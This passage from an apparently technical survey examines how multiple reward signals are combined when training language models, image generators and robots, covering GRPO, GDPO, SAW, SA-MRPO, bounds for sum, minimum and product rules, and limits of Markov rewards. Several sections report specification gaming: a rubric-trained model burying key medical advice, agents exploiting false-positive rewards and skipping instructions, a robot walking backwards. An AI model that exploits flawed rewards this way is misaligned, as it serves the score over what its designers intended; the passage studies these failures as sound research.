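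The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the sum across ProRubric's groups, which still favours extra material. But the version with a single group has no such sum and ended at 36.9, so something else probably accounts for most of the remaining 17 points. Mahmoud and colleagues, who reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026, blamed rubrics that leave out important failures. That explanation fits here, since no criterion in the original rubrics forbids burying the key advice.

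Another result suggests that the loss was avoidable. The researchers also trained the model to imitate published answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. This model reached 66.3 on appropriateness and scored slightly above ProRubric on HealthBench overall (35.1 against 34.7). Imitating good answers gives a model no chance to discover shortcuts for collecting points, but this model did worse than the untrained one on tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

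A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both measures, and no physician read them. On an existing set of physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as often as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). Two judges also compared answers without seeing any rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. They disagreed about ProRubric, with the first preferring the untrained model's answers in 33% of decided pairs and the second in 80%.

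The effect also depended on the subject. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers can't yet explain. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, so a model can't satisfy them by naming things. In science, keeping the wording and changing only the rule recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

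In the single-group version, all the answers that the training algorithm compared received the same reward in about two thirds of cases, so the model learned nothing from those cases.

### Comparing answers within a group

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many researchers use to train language models. An algorithm of this kind needs to know whether an answer is better than the model's usual answers to that question. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain, the older algorithm PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate this. GRPO saves the memory that the critic needs by having the model write several answers to each question and comparing their rewards. If the rewards in the group are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $j$ has the advantage

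$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0.

With several goals, the usual practice is to add up each answer's rewards, then compute its advantage by subtracting the mean total for that question and dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers per question. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and the advantages are again −1 and +1, so an answer that meets both goals gets the same advantage as one that meets only one.

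GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

It then rescales these sums over the whole batch of questions, which keeps their relative sizes.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
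| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 1, each meeting a different goal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With equal weights, GDPO gives zero advantages when three answers each meet exactly one of two goals, even if they don't all meet the same one. Liu and colleagues claim the advantages are nonzero, but one reward is always 1 minus the other, so the two normalised values cancel.

GDPO does separate such answers when the group also contains one with a different total. Suppose two of four answers meet only the first goal, one meets only the second, and one meets neither. GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives 0.42 to each of the two that met the first goal and 0.73 to the one that met the second, because fewer answers met that goal. But GDPO still adds the rewards, so a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another.

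### What GDPO changed in practice

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call external tools, with one reward for the right format (0 or 1) and one for the right call (−3 to 3). The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Correct calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Same model, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
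| Same model, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both goals, but this could be because it keeps more information or because it removes a difference in scale. In the plain sum, the reward for the call covers a range six times as wide as that of the reward for the format. Normalising each reward first removes this difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A simpler change, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but with that change the smaller model never learned the format.

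In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Across three models and five tests, models trained with GDPO exceeded the limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in 10, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO overstates the accuracy results.

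Both methods met the length goal within about 100 steps, but correctness fell at first. Lowering the weight of the length reward did little to prevent this. Halving the weight barely changed how often answers were too long, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers. This changes the reward from $c + \ell$ to $c + c\,\ell$, where $c$ stands for correct and $\ell$ for short enough. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

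| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, $c + \ell$ | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, $c + \ell$ | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, $c + c\,\ell$ | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, $c + c\,\ell$ | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, switching from the old reward to the new one raised accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the old reward. Only the model trained with both GDPO and the new reward was more accurate than the untrained model.

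In a programming experiment with the same conditional length reward, GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

### Rewards that are almost at their maximum

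Normalising each reward can amplify noise once the model has nearly mastered a goal. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, give an example with four answers. On a goal the model has already learned, the rewards differ by only 0.05 in either direction, which is mostly noise. GDPO stretches these differences to ±1.41, almost as much as the 1.73 it gives to a real improvement on the other goal, so the noise determines which answer ranks first.

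SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean. A yes-or-no reward that 90% of answers earn gets a weight of 0.33, and one that 10% earn gets a weight of 3, so the goal the model rarely meets gets nine times the weight. A designer can still multiply these by fixed weights to express priorities.

On tool calling, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. GDPO alone did worse than GRPO on the larger model (35.6% against 36.3%), whereas Liu and colleagues had found the opposite with a different version of the benchmark.

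Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure more directly how far a goal is from its maximum. If $s_k$ is the average reward for goal $k$ as a fraction of its possible range, their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies the goal's weight by

$$(1 - s_k)^\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a goal at 95% of its range keeps 5% of its weight and one at 30% keeps 70%, so the second goal counts 14 times as much. The log-sigmoid rule described earlier also reduces the weight of goals that are nearly met, but separately for each answer, whereas SA-MRPO gives each goal one weight for the whole batch.

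In mathematics, models trained with SA-MRPO were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. They exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15, though never in more than 1.7% of answers. Each of these figures comes from one training run. A further test trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be correct and brief, with two or three runs per method.

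| Training | Average accuracy on four tests | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

Of the seven trained methods, only SA-MRPO had a higher average accuracy than the untrained model. But on AIME, the hardest of the four tests, every method lost at least 20 percentage points. AIME problems tend to need long solutions, which the reward for brevity discouraged. A higher average can therefore hide a large loss on the questions where two goals conflict most.

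The method's formula doesn't require a goal to stay met once its weight has fallen. A goal the model can never meet keeps almost its full weight, because $s_k$ stays low. Raw cosine similarities would cause the same problem unless the designer rescaled them, since a perfect match with a cosine of 0.3 would count as 70% unmet.

### A sum of three image scores

In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on the unweighted sum of three scores. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and HPSv2 and PickScore predict human preference. They compared seven training methods, all starting from the same version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which produces an image in four steps.

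Five of the methods work much like GRPO. They generate 24 images for each prompt, add up each image's three scores, and favour images with above-average totals. The other two, FewStepOPSD and ReFL, calculate how small changes to an image would affect its total, and train the generator to change its images in the direction that raises the total. The table shows the scores after 400 rounds of training.

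| Method | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | PickScore | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.289 | 0.297 | 0.864 | 1.450 |
| FewStepGRPO | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.867 | 1.461 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 0.279 | 0.308 | 0.890 | 1.477 |
| DMDAWM | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.891 | 1.498 |
| MeanFlowNFT | 0.281 | 0.329 | 0.899 | 1.509 |
| DMDNFT | 0.285 | 0.332 | 0.902 | 1.519 |
| ReFL | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.938 | 1.623 |
| FewStepOPSD | 0.322 | 0.373 | 0.946 | 1.641 |

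The sum rose with every method, but with the five group-based ones the match to the prompt got slightly worse, which larger gains in predicted preference offset. The drops are small, between 0.004 and 0.010, and each result comes from a single run. Lin and colleagues also measured the scores on prompts from a different collection than the training prompts. Still, the match to the prompt fell with all five methods.

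The loss of information that GDPO corrects is probably not the main cause, because these five methods divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch rather than over each group. An image far above its group's average therefore keeps a larger advantage than one just above it. A better match was also achievable, since versions of the group-based methods that concentrated on CLIPScore raised it.

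A likelier explanation is that a group-based method uses only each image's total score. If the preference scores vary more from image to image than the match does, they largely determine which images count as good. The two gradient-based methods use more information, because the gradient of a sum includes the gradient of every term. They can therefore find a way to improve the match even when its effect on the total is small. But they still maximise a sum, which doesn't guarantee that every score will rise.

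A similar pattern appeared when Lin and colleagues trained a video generator on four rewards, one of them for matching the text. Two closely related measures of visual preference made up 96% of the combined reward. DMDNFT increased the total most, from 16.54 to 17.93, but its text-matching score fell from 1.85 to 1.68. Text-matching scores fell with all five group-based methods and rose slightly with the two gradient-based ones, but this time the gradient-based methods ended with a slightly lower total than before training.

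One reason was that only the two visual preference rewards had usable gradients. CLIPScore has a gradient because CLIP is a neural network. A program that checks the spelling of text in an image has no gradient, and neither does a judge that answers yes or no. The methods that raised all three image scores need the reward's gradient, so they can't train directly on a rubric's verdicts.

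## What a combined reward guarantees when the scores are right

Suppose every score is correct, so that 1 means the goal is fully met, 0 means it is not met at all, and values in between measure partial success as the designer intends. A high combined reward then guarantees something about each goal, and how much it guarantees depends on the combination rule and the number of goals.

Even if inferred returns rank episodes in the right order, a change of policy that raises the average inferred return may not raise the average true return. Rahman and Wachs state a lemma that it always does, but a small example contradicts the lemma.

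| Episode | True return | Inferred return |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9 | 1 |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |

The inferred returns rank the three episodes correctly. A policy that always produces the good episode has an inferred return of 1 and a true return of 9. A policy that produces the bad and the excellent episode equally often averages 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the average inferred return but lowers the true one, so the sizes of the scores have to be right as well as their order.

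### Bounds on each goal

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the scores for $n$ goals. If their minimum is at least $1-\varepsilon$, every score is at least $1-\varepsilon$ by definition. The product gives the same guarantee, because multiplying a score by numbers no larger than 1 cannot increase it:

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_n \le x_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The mean guarantees much less. If it is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the shortfalls $1-x_i$ add up to at most $n\varepsilon$, and a single goal may account for all of that. The guarantee is therefore only

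$$x_i \ge 1 - n\varepsilon.$$

If ten goals have a mean score of 0.95, nine may score 1 while the tenth scores 0.5. When the weights $w_i$ are unequal and add up to 1, a weighted sum of $1-\varepsilon$ guarantees that goal $i$ scores at least $1-\varepsilon/w_i$. For example, if the mug has a weight of 0.9 and the drawer 0.1, a weighted sum of 0.95 guarantees a score of at least 0.94 for the mug but only 0.5 for the drawer.

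The table shows the lowest score that one goal can have when the combined reward is 0.95.

| Combination rule | 2 goals | 10 goals | 20 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or product | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

The rules hardly differ with two goals, but with twenty, an agent can ignore one goal completely and still have a mean of 0.95. The log-sigmoid sum of Wang and colleagues gives the same guarantee as the product, but on a log scale. All its terms are negative, so a total of −0.05 means that each goal has a probability of at least $e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.95.

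A high product gives a strong guarantee but is hard to reach. For a product of 0.95, ten equal scores have to be about 0.995 each, whereas a mean of 0.95 needs only 0.95 from each. A low product is also hard to interpret. A value of 0.35 may come from ten goals at 0.9, which the designer might find acceptable, or from nine perfect scores and one of 0.35. A low minimum always means that at least one goal has a low score, though it doesn't show which one.

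### From single moments to whole episodes

An agent's return adds up many steps, so a high return allows some bad ones. Suppose the reward is the minimum of the scores at each step and averages 0.95 over an episode. The average shortfall is then 0.05. Every step at which some goal scores 0.8 or lower has a shortfall of at least 0.2. If such steps make up a share $f$ of the episode, then $0.2f \le 0.05$, so $f$ is at most a quarter. In general, when the average is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the share of steps at which some goal scores $1-\delta$ or lower is at most

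$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

At most 10% of the steps can have a goal at 0.5 or lower, and at most 5% can have a goal at 0.

The bound doesn't limit when the bad steps happen. In an episode of 100 steps, the arm may keep the kitchen perfect for 95 steps and then pull the drawer open for the last five. A designer who cares about the final state therefore has to check it separately. Similarly, an average of 0.95 over 20 episodes can come from 19 perfect episodes and one in which the agent achieves nothing.

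Discounting weakens the guarantee for later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 300 steps carries about 5% of the total weight. An arm that satisfies both goals perfectly for 300 steps and then fails at both forever still earns about 95% of the highest possible return.

However, a lower average doesn't prove failure. If the minimum stays at 0 until the work is finished, and even the best arm needs 20 of the 100 steps to finish it, the average cannot exceed 0.8.

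Separate totals for each goal also prove something about how often the goals hold together, provided the totals are high. At any step, the shortfall of the minimum is no larger than the sum of the goals' shortfalls. If goal $i$ averages $1-\varepsilon_i$ over the episode, the per-step minimum therefore averages at least

$$1-(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_n).$$

The alternating arm in the earlier example averaged 0.55 on each of its two goals, which guarantees an average minimum of 0.1. An average of 0.95 on each goal would guarantee 0.9. With ten goals at that average, the guarantee falls to 0.5, so the order in which the designer adds scores and combines goals matters more as the number of goals grows.

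### Pareto optimality

The bounds above apply to any policy with a high enough reward. A different guarantee, about Pareto optimality, applies to a policy with the highest possible reward, even if that reward is low. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return for goal $i$ under policy $\pi$. Any policy that maximises the weighted sum

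$$w_1J_1(\pi)+\dots+w_nJ_n(\pi), \qquad \text{all } w_i>0,$$

is Pareto optimal. If some other policy did at least as well on every goal and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the assumption. All the weights have to be positive, because an agent has no reason to improve a goal with a weight of 0, even when the improvement costs nothing.

In the kitchen example, this means that if the arm could close the drawer without lowering the mug's return, the best policy would close it. But if closing the drawer always slightly lowers the mug's return, a policy that shelves the mug perfectly and never touches the drawer is Pareto optimal, since every policy that does better on the drawer does worse on the mug. A Pareto optimal policy may therefore leave any number of goals unmet, because Pareto optimality compares it with the available alternatives and not with what the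 designer asked for.

The converse of the guarantee is false, because some Pareto optimal policies, like the balanced kitchen, aren't best under any choice of weights.

Other rules give weaker versions of the guarantee. If one kitchen scores 0.5 on both goals and another scores 0.5 on the mug and 0.9 on the drawer, the minimum is 0.5 for both, so the agent may settle for the worse one. Adding a small fraction of the mean to the minimum breaks the tie. Taking the minimum at every step can also favour a policy with lower totals on every goal, as it did with the steady arm over the alternating one.

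### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

All these guarantees concern a reward that the designer has already chosen, but for some tasks no suitable Markov reward exists. A task can be stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might produce. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these three ways of stating a task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures. The theorem establishes this only for some environments, although Abel and Ho restate it as if every finite environment had such a task. An environment with only one possible policy is a trivial exception to their version.

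Loosening the requirement slightly can make a task expressible. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. But if the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, the designer can give the second action a lower reward in each state.

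Abel and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Because the tasks were random, the share is weak evidence about tasks that people want done.

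For finite environments, Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either constructs a matching reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and the task, which a designer who has only a written goal and camera images doesn't have. They also prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A reward that matches the designer's wishes in one kitchen may therefore not match them in another.

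Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a designer who has one reward per goal and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on those goals. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, some weighted sum of the separate rewards produces it too. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot rank policies by their lowest return, by the number of thresholds they reach, by one return subject to a limit on another, or by the goals in strict order of priority. For the lowest return, the exception is when the same goal has the lowest return under every policy, so the other goals never affect the ranking.

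The arm that wipes a table and a counter with one cloth shows why. At each step it wipes one surface or the other. Suppose the designer works out the expected share of steps that each policy spends on each surface, and ranks policies by the smaller share.

| Policy | Table | Counter | Smaller total | Average of a single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the table | 1 | 0 | 0 | $a$ |
| Always the counter | 0 | 1 | 0 | $b$ |
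| A coin toss at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $(a+b)/2$ |

Suppose the single reward assigns $a$ to wiping the table and $b$ to wiping the counter. The designer ranks the coin toss between them first, but its expected reward, $(a+b)/2$, cannot exceed both $a$ and $b$ for any values of the two.

This limit applies to rules that combine returns. A designer can still take the minimum of the scores at every step, since the minimum depends only on the current state and is an ordinary Markov reward. A designer can also add memory to the state. If the state records how long the arm has spent on each surface, the reward can be higher for wiping the neglected one. Abel and Ho mention work from 2025 that extends the state in a similar way, so that an agent can aim to keep a return within a given range.

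Memory doesn't help when the requirement concerns averages over many episodes. Suppose the arm can wipe only one surface per episode, and the designer wants each surface wiped in half of them. A coin toss at the start of each episode does this, but its average reward again cannot exceed that of the better fixed choice. This preference is odd for a kitchen but makes more sense when the goals belong to different people, who may regard a lottery as the fair way to share something indivisible. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with one published in 1955 by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if a group's preferences follow expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

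A combined reward is similarly limited in how it can express caution about risk. A designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Rewriting the reward therefore cannot make the agent more cautious while keeping that order. Such a rewrite can work in an environment where only some sequences are possible, but the designer has to know that environment in detail.

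These results require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is demanding. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, Skalse and Abate show that some Markov reward makes it optimal. They require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. An alternative is to keep the rewards separate and adjust the policy to increase a smooth function of the returns. They sketch such an algorithm, and Balanced Policy Gradient, described earlier, takes a similar approach.

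### The dispute over a single number

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they belong and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. As practical evidence, they cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned to balance influence against territory without a separate reward for either.

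Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases, which they expect a solution to the general problem to cover too. They distinguish their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues a reward, from the reward hypothesis, which is about what rewards can express.

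Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept this account for knowledge, learning and imitation, but reject the use of a single number as the reward. They point out that a weighted sum cannot favour every Pareto optimal solution and that no single number represents a strict order of priority. They also argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for a single reward, because a single reward is a list with one entry. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also adapt quickly when its priorities change, whereas an agent that has observed only the total has no basis for doing so.

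Vamplew and colleagues also argue that one signal could not combine animals' separate drives, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Different urgency alone doesn't establish this, because a single reward can depend on the state and penalise pain at once but hunger only when it becomes severe. They also warn that building general AI around a single reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

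*Reward is not enough* (2022) objects to reward maximisation as a whole, not just to the use of a single number. It traces the idea to the economists' model of a purely self-interested person, argues that it overlaps substantially with a radical form of behaviourism, and considers it an incomplete account of intelligence.

The 2024 theorems support Vamplew and colleagues on Markov rewards, but they don't refute Silver and colleagues, whose definition of an environment lets the reward depend on the entire history. A single reward that depends on history can express caution about the total return or a requirement that several goals hold by the end. It still can't express strict priority or preferences about averages, because these violate the axioms of expected utility. Abel and Ho (2026) also list constrained, risk-sensitive and strictly ordered goals as more expressive than Markov reward,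 and they treat the choice of axioms as an open question.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a designer should have preferences that break those axioms. For written goals about a kitchen or a medical answer, the designer usually cares about each result, and can give it a single score in which doing well on one goal makes up little for doing badly on another. An agent with a list of rewards also needs a rule for choosing between policies, and if that rule scores complete results, it again produces a single number. The argument about changing priorities is stronger, since it doesn't depend on what a single number can express. A designer who trains with one reward can still act on that argument by recording the separate scores, which also show which goal caused a low total.

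### Goals that conflict and training that stops short

If the minimum is high, the goals must be compatible, because the agent has just met them together. A low minimum is ambiguous. If it stays at 0.5, the agent may have failed to learn, or a higher score may be impossible in that kitchen. In the earlier example of the sloping shelf and the sprung drawer, the best possible policy met each goal only halfway, so even a perfectly trained agent would have looked mediocre. The goal-oriented values of the Boolean task algebra can be used to detect an impossible request, but only when that theorem's conditions hold.

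Impossible goals also affect what the agent learns about the other goals. If no policy can reach any of the designer's thresholds, a rule that counts thresholds ranks all policies equally. For a constrained task, the version Skalse and Abate analyse ranks policies by the constrained goal until they reach its threshold. If no policy reaches it, the goal the designer wanted to maximise does not affect the ranking.

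The reward also doesn't show how far the policy is from the best one, so the Pareto guarantee may not apply to the agent that training produces. Lin and colleagues trained image generators with seven methods, all using the same sum of three scores. The best method scored higher on all three than any of the five group-based methods, so those five results were not Pareto optimal, even though the sum had risen each time. The designer could see this only by comparing them with a better result.

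### What the goals leave out

Rahman and Wachs trained a simulated two-legged robot with the prompt "a robot walking upright steadily". It learned to walk stably and upright, but it consistently walked backwards. The prompt doesn't mention a direction, so even a perfect judge would have given this behaviour a high score.

The researchers' own measure of success, average episode length, didn't reveal the problem either. It reflects how long the robot stays up. After up to 500,000 steps of training, the robots trained on the prompt walked the wrong way but averaged 715 steps per episode, compared with 476 for robots trained on the benchmark's own reward.

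The experiment isn't a clean test of a correct score. As described earlier, a prompt about a collapsed robot ranked episodes almost the same way, so the robot may have earned most of its reward just by staying up. Rahman and Wachs also wrote a prompt that specified walking to the right. It ranked episodes from partly trained agents slightly more accurately (Kendall's τ of 0.886 instead of 0.859), but they don't report training a robot on it. Naming the direction may not be enough if the encoder barely distinguishes left from right.

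An omission does no harm when the designer has no preference. In another experiment, Rahman and Wachs asked a four-legged robot to spin in place while staying balanced. It learned to spin anticlockwise. This prompt didn't specify a direction either, but clockwise would have been just as good.

Separate rewards would not have corrected the walker, because they cannot score a goal that nobody wrote down. A stricter combination rule does not help either, because the minimum covers only the written goals. For example, an arm that glues the mug to the shelf and jams the drawer shut scores 1 on both kitchen goals.

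Some omissions are also hard to fix by adding another sentence about how the scene should look. A designer might add that the arm should always be able to return the kitchen to its original state. This goal is about what the arm could do, which a picture of the kitchen doesn't show. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, but in general no single reward can express it in all of them. Before writing the reward, the designer would have to work out which states the arm can still return from, and repeat this for each new kitchen.

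## What remains when the scores are wrong

A trained model's scores are never exactly right, and the guarantees above weaken as the errors grow. A few guarantees still hold if the scores at least rank behaviour correctly. If the model scores some failures as successes, training tends to produce those failures.

### Scores that are right only in order

The three-episode example above contradicts the lemma of Rahman and Wachs, although the inferred returns (0, 1 and 10) rank the episodes exactly as the true returns (0, 9 and 10) do. Their proof sketch assumes that training makes high-scoring episodes more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. But an agent chooses actions, not episodes, and a single action can have several outcomes. Suppose that carrying the mug carefully always produces the good episode, while throwing it onto the shelf is equally likely to produce the excellent episode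 or the bad one. If the arm throws with probability $p$, its average returns are

$$\text{inferred} = 1 + 4p, \qquad \text{true} = 9 - 4p.$$

Every increase in $p$ raises the inferred average and lowers the true one, so training pushes the arm towards always throwing.

The episode with the highest inferred return still has the highest true return. If some policy can produce that episode every time, a policy that is best under the inferred returns is also best under the true ones. A change that only moves probability from lower-ranked to higher-ranked episodes also doesn't lower the expected true return. Throwing would meet this condition if it led to the good or the excellent episode but never to the bad one.

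Scores that rank outcomes correctly on each goal can still rank them incorrectly when combined. Suppose the drawer's score is exact, but the mug's score is the fourth power of the true level. Of any two kitchens, the one with the better-placed mug still gets the higher mug score.

| Kitchen | True levels (mug, drawer) | True minimum | Scores (mug, drawer) | Minimum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
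| First | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13, 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.66, 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first kitchen has the higher true minimum, but the second gets the higher reward. The minimum compares the mug's score with the drawer's, so the two scores need a common scale. If both scores were the fourth powers of the true levels, the minimum would rank the kitchens correctly. The mean could still give a wrong ranking, since true levels of 0.5 and 0.5 have a higher mean than 0.8 and 0.1, but their fourth powers have a lower mean.

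If the designer knows only that each score puts kitchens in the right order, the only safe comparison is between two kitchens where one is at least as good as the other on every goal. Any rule that never reduces the reward when a score rises will rank that kitchen no lower. Such pairs become rare as goals are added. If the levels on different goals are independent, one of two random kitchens is at least as good as the other on every goal half the time with two goals, but only once in 512 times with ten.

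### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has five goals, each with its own yes-or-no detector, and gets a reward only when all five detectors report success. Each detector correctly reports 90% of successes and wrongly reports 5% of failures as successes, and the errors are independent.

| Goals the scene fails | Probability that all five detectors accept it |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| One | 3.3% |
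| Two | 0.2% |

The detectors therefore miss 41% of complete successes. If their errors were not independent, the 59% they catch could be anything from 50%, if no two detectors ever fail on the same scene, to 90%, if they all fail on the same scenes, such as dark ones.

The 3.3% matters when incomplete scenes are much more common than complete ones. If 1% of the scenes an agent visits meet all five goals and 10% fail exactly one, about 36% of the rewards given to these two groups go to scenes that fail a goal.

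Training makes this worse. A detector usually gives the same picture the same score, so an agent that finds a wrongly accepted scene can keep returning to it. If an arm can reach 100 clearly different scenes that each fail one goal, and the errors on them are independent, there is a 96% chance that the detectors accept at least one. That scene may also be easier to reach than a real success because the arm has one fewer goal to meet.

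### What false positives do to agents

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied these errors in agents that follow a list of written instructions, using Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a MiniGrid task that requires touching objects in order. A version of CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play, scored the agent's behaviour against the current instruction. In the basic system, the agent moved to the next instruction once it had received a fixed total reward for the current one, whether or not it had carried that instruction out. False positives could therefore also move the agent to the wrong instruction, much as a wrong proposition moves a reward machine to the wrong state.

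The researchers first took recordings that matched their instructions and altered either the recording or the instruction. They played recordings backwards and added "do not" to instructions. They also joined two tasks, then swapped their order or removed one of them in either the recording or the text. The altered pairs still received high scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches. Removing a task from the text is a poor test, however, because the recording still shows the agent doing the remaining task, so a high score is correct.

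During training, agents collected rewards across large areas of the game, and in Montezuma's Revenge they were even rewarded for falling off cliffs. To isolate the effect of such errors, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with simulated scorers that read the agent's position from the game. All the agents below also received a novelty bonus, and their task was to leave through a particular door. The learning score is the area under the reward curve, which is larger for agents that learn sooner.

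| Instruction reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The agent with no instruction reward shows what happens when a scorer misses every success, and it did better than both agents with false positives. In the last row, an agent that carries out every instruction still earns the highest possible total, so the reward ranks the best behaviour correctly. But most agents never learned that behaviour. They kept walking to the door without the key, because they were rewarded for the final instruction even when they had skipped the earlier ones.

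In a second comparison, Huang and colleagues either removed the reward from a given percentage of the rewarded states or added small one-off rewards to the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more harm, but they also far outnumbered the removed ones, because the map has far more locations than the task has rewarded states.

They also offer a theoretical argument that treats the score as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn. If this estimate is never too high, the agent's loss from relying on it has a known upper limit. Overestimates add a second term to the limit, which can grow as the agent is drawn to overrated states. But a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher.

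### A more cautious reward

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, pays only when the similarity score passes a threshold, and only once per instruction. It also pays less for an instruction that seems to succeed all the time. For instruction $l$ and recent behaviour $\tau$, the reward is

$$r = \max\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l\mid\tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\; 0\bigr),$$

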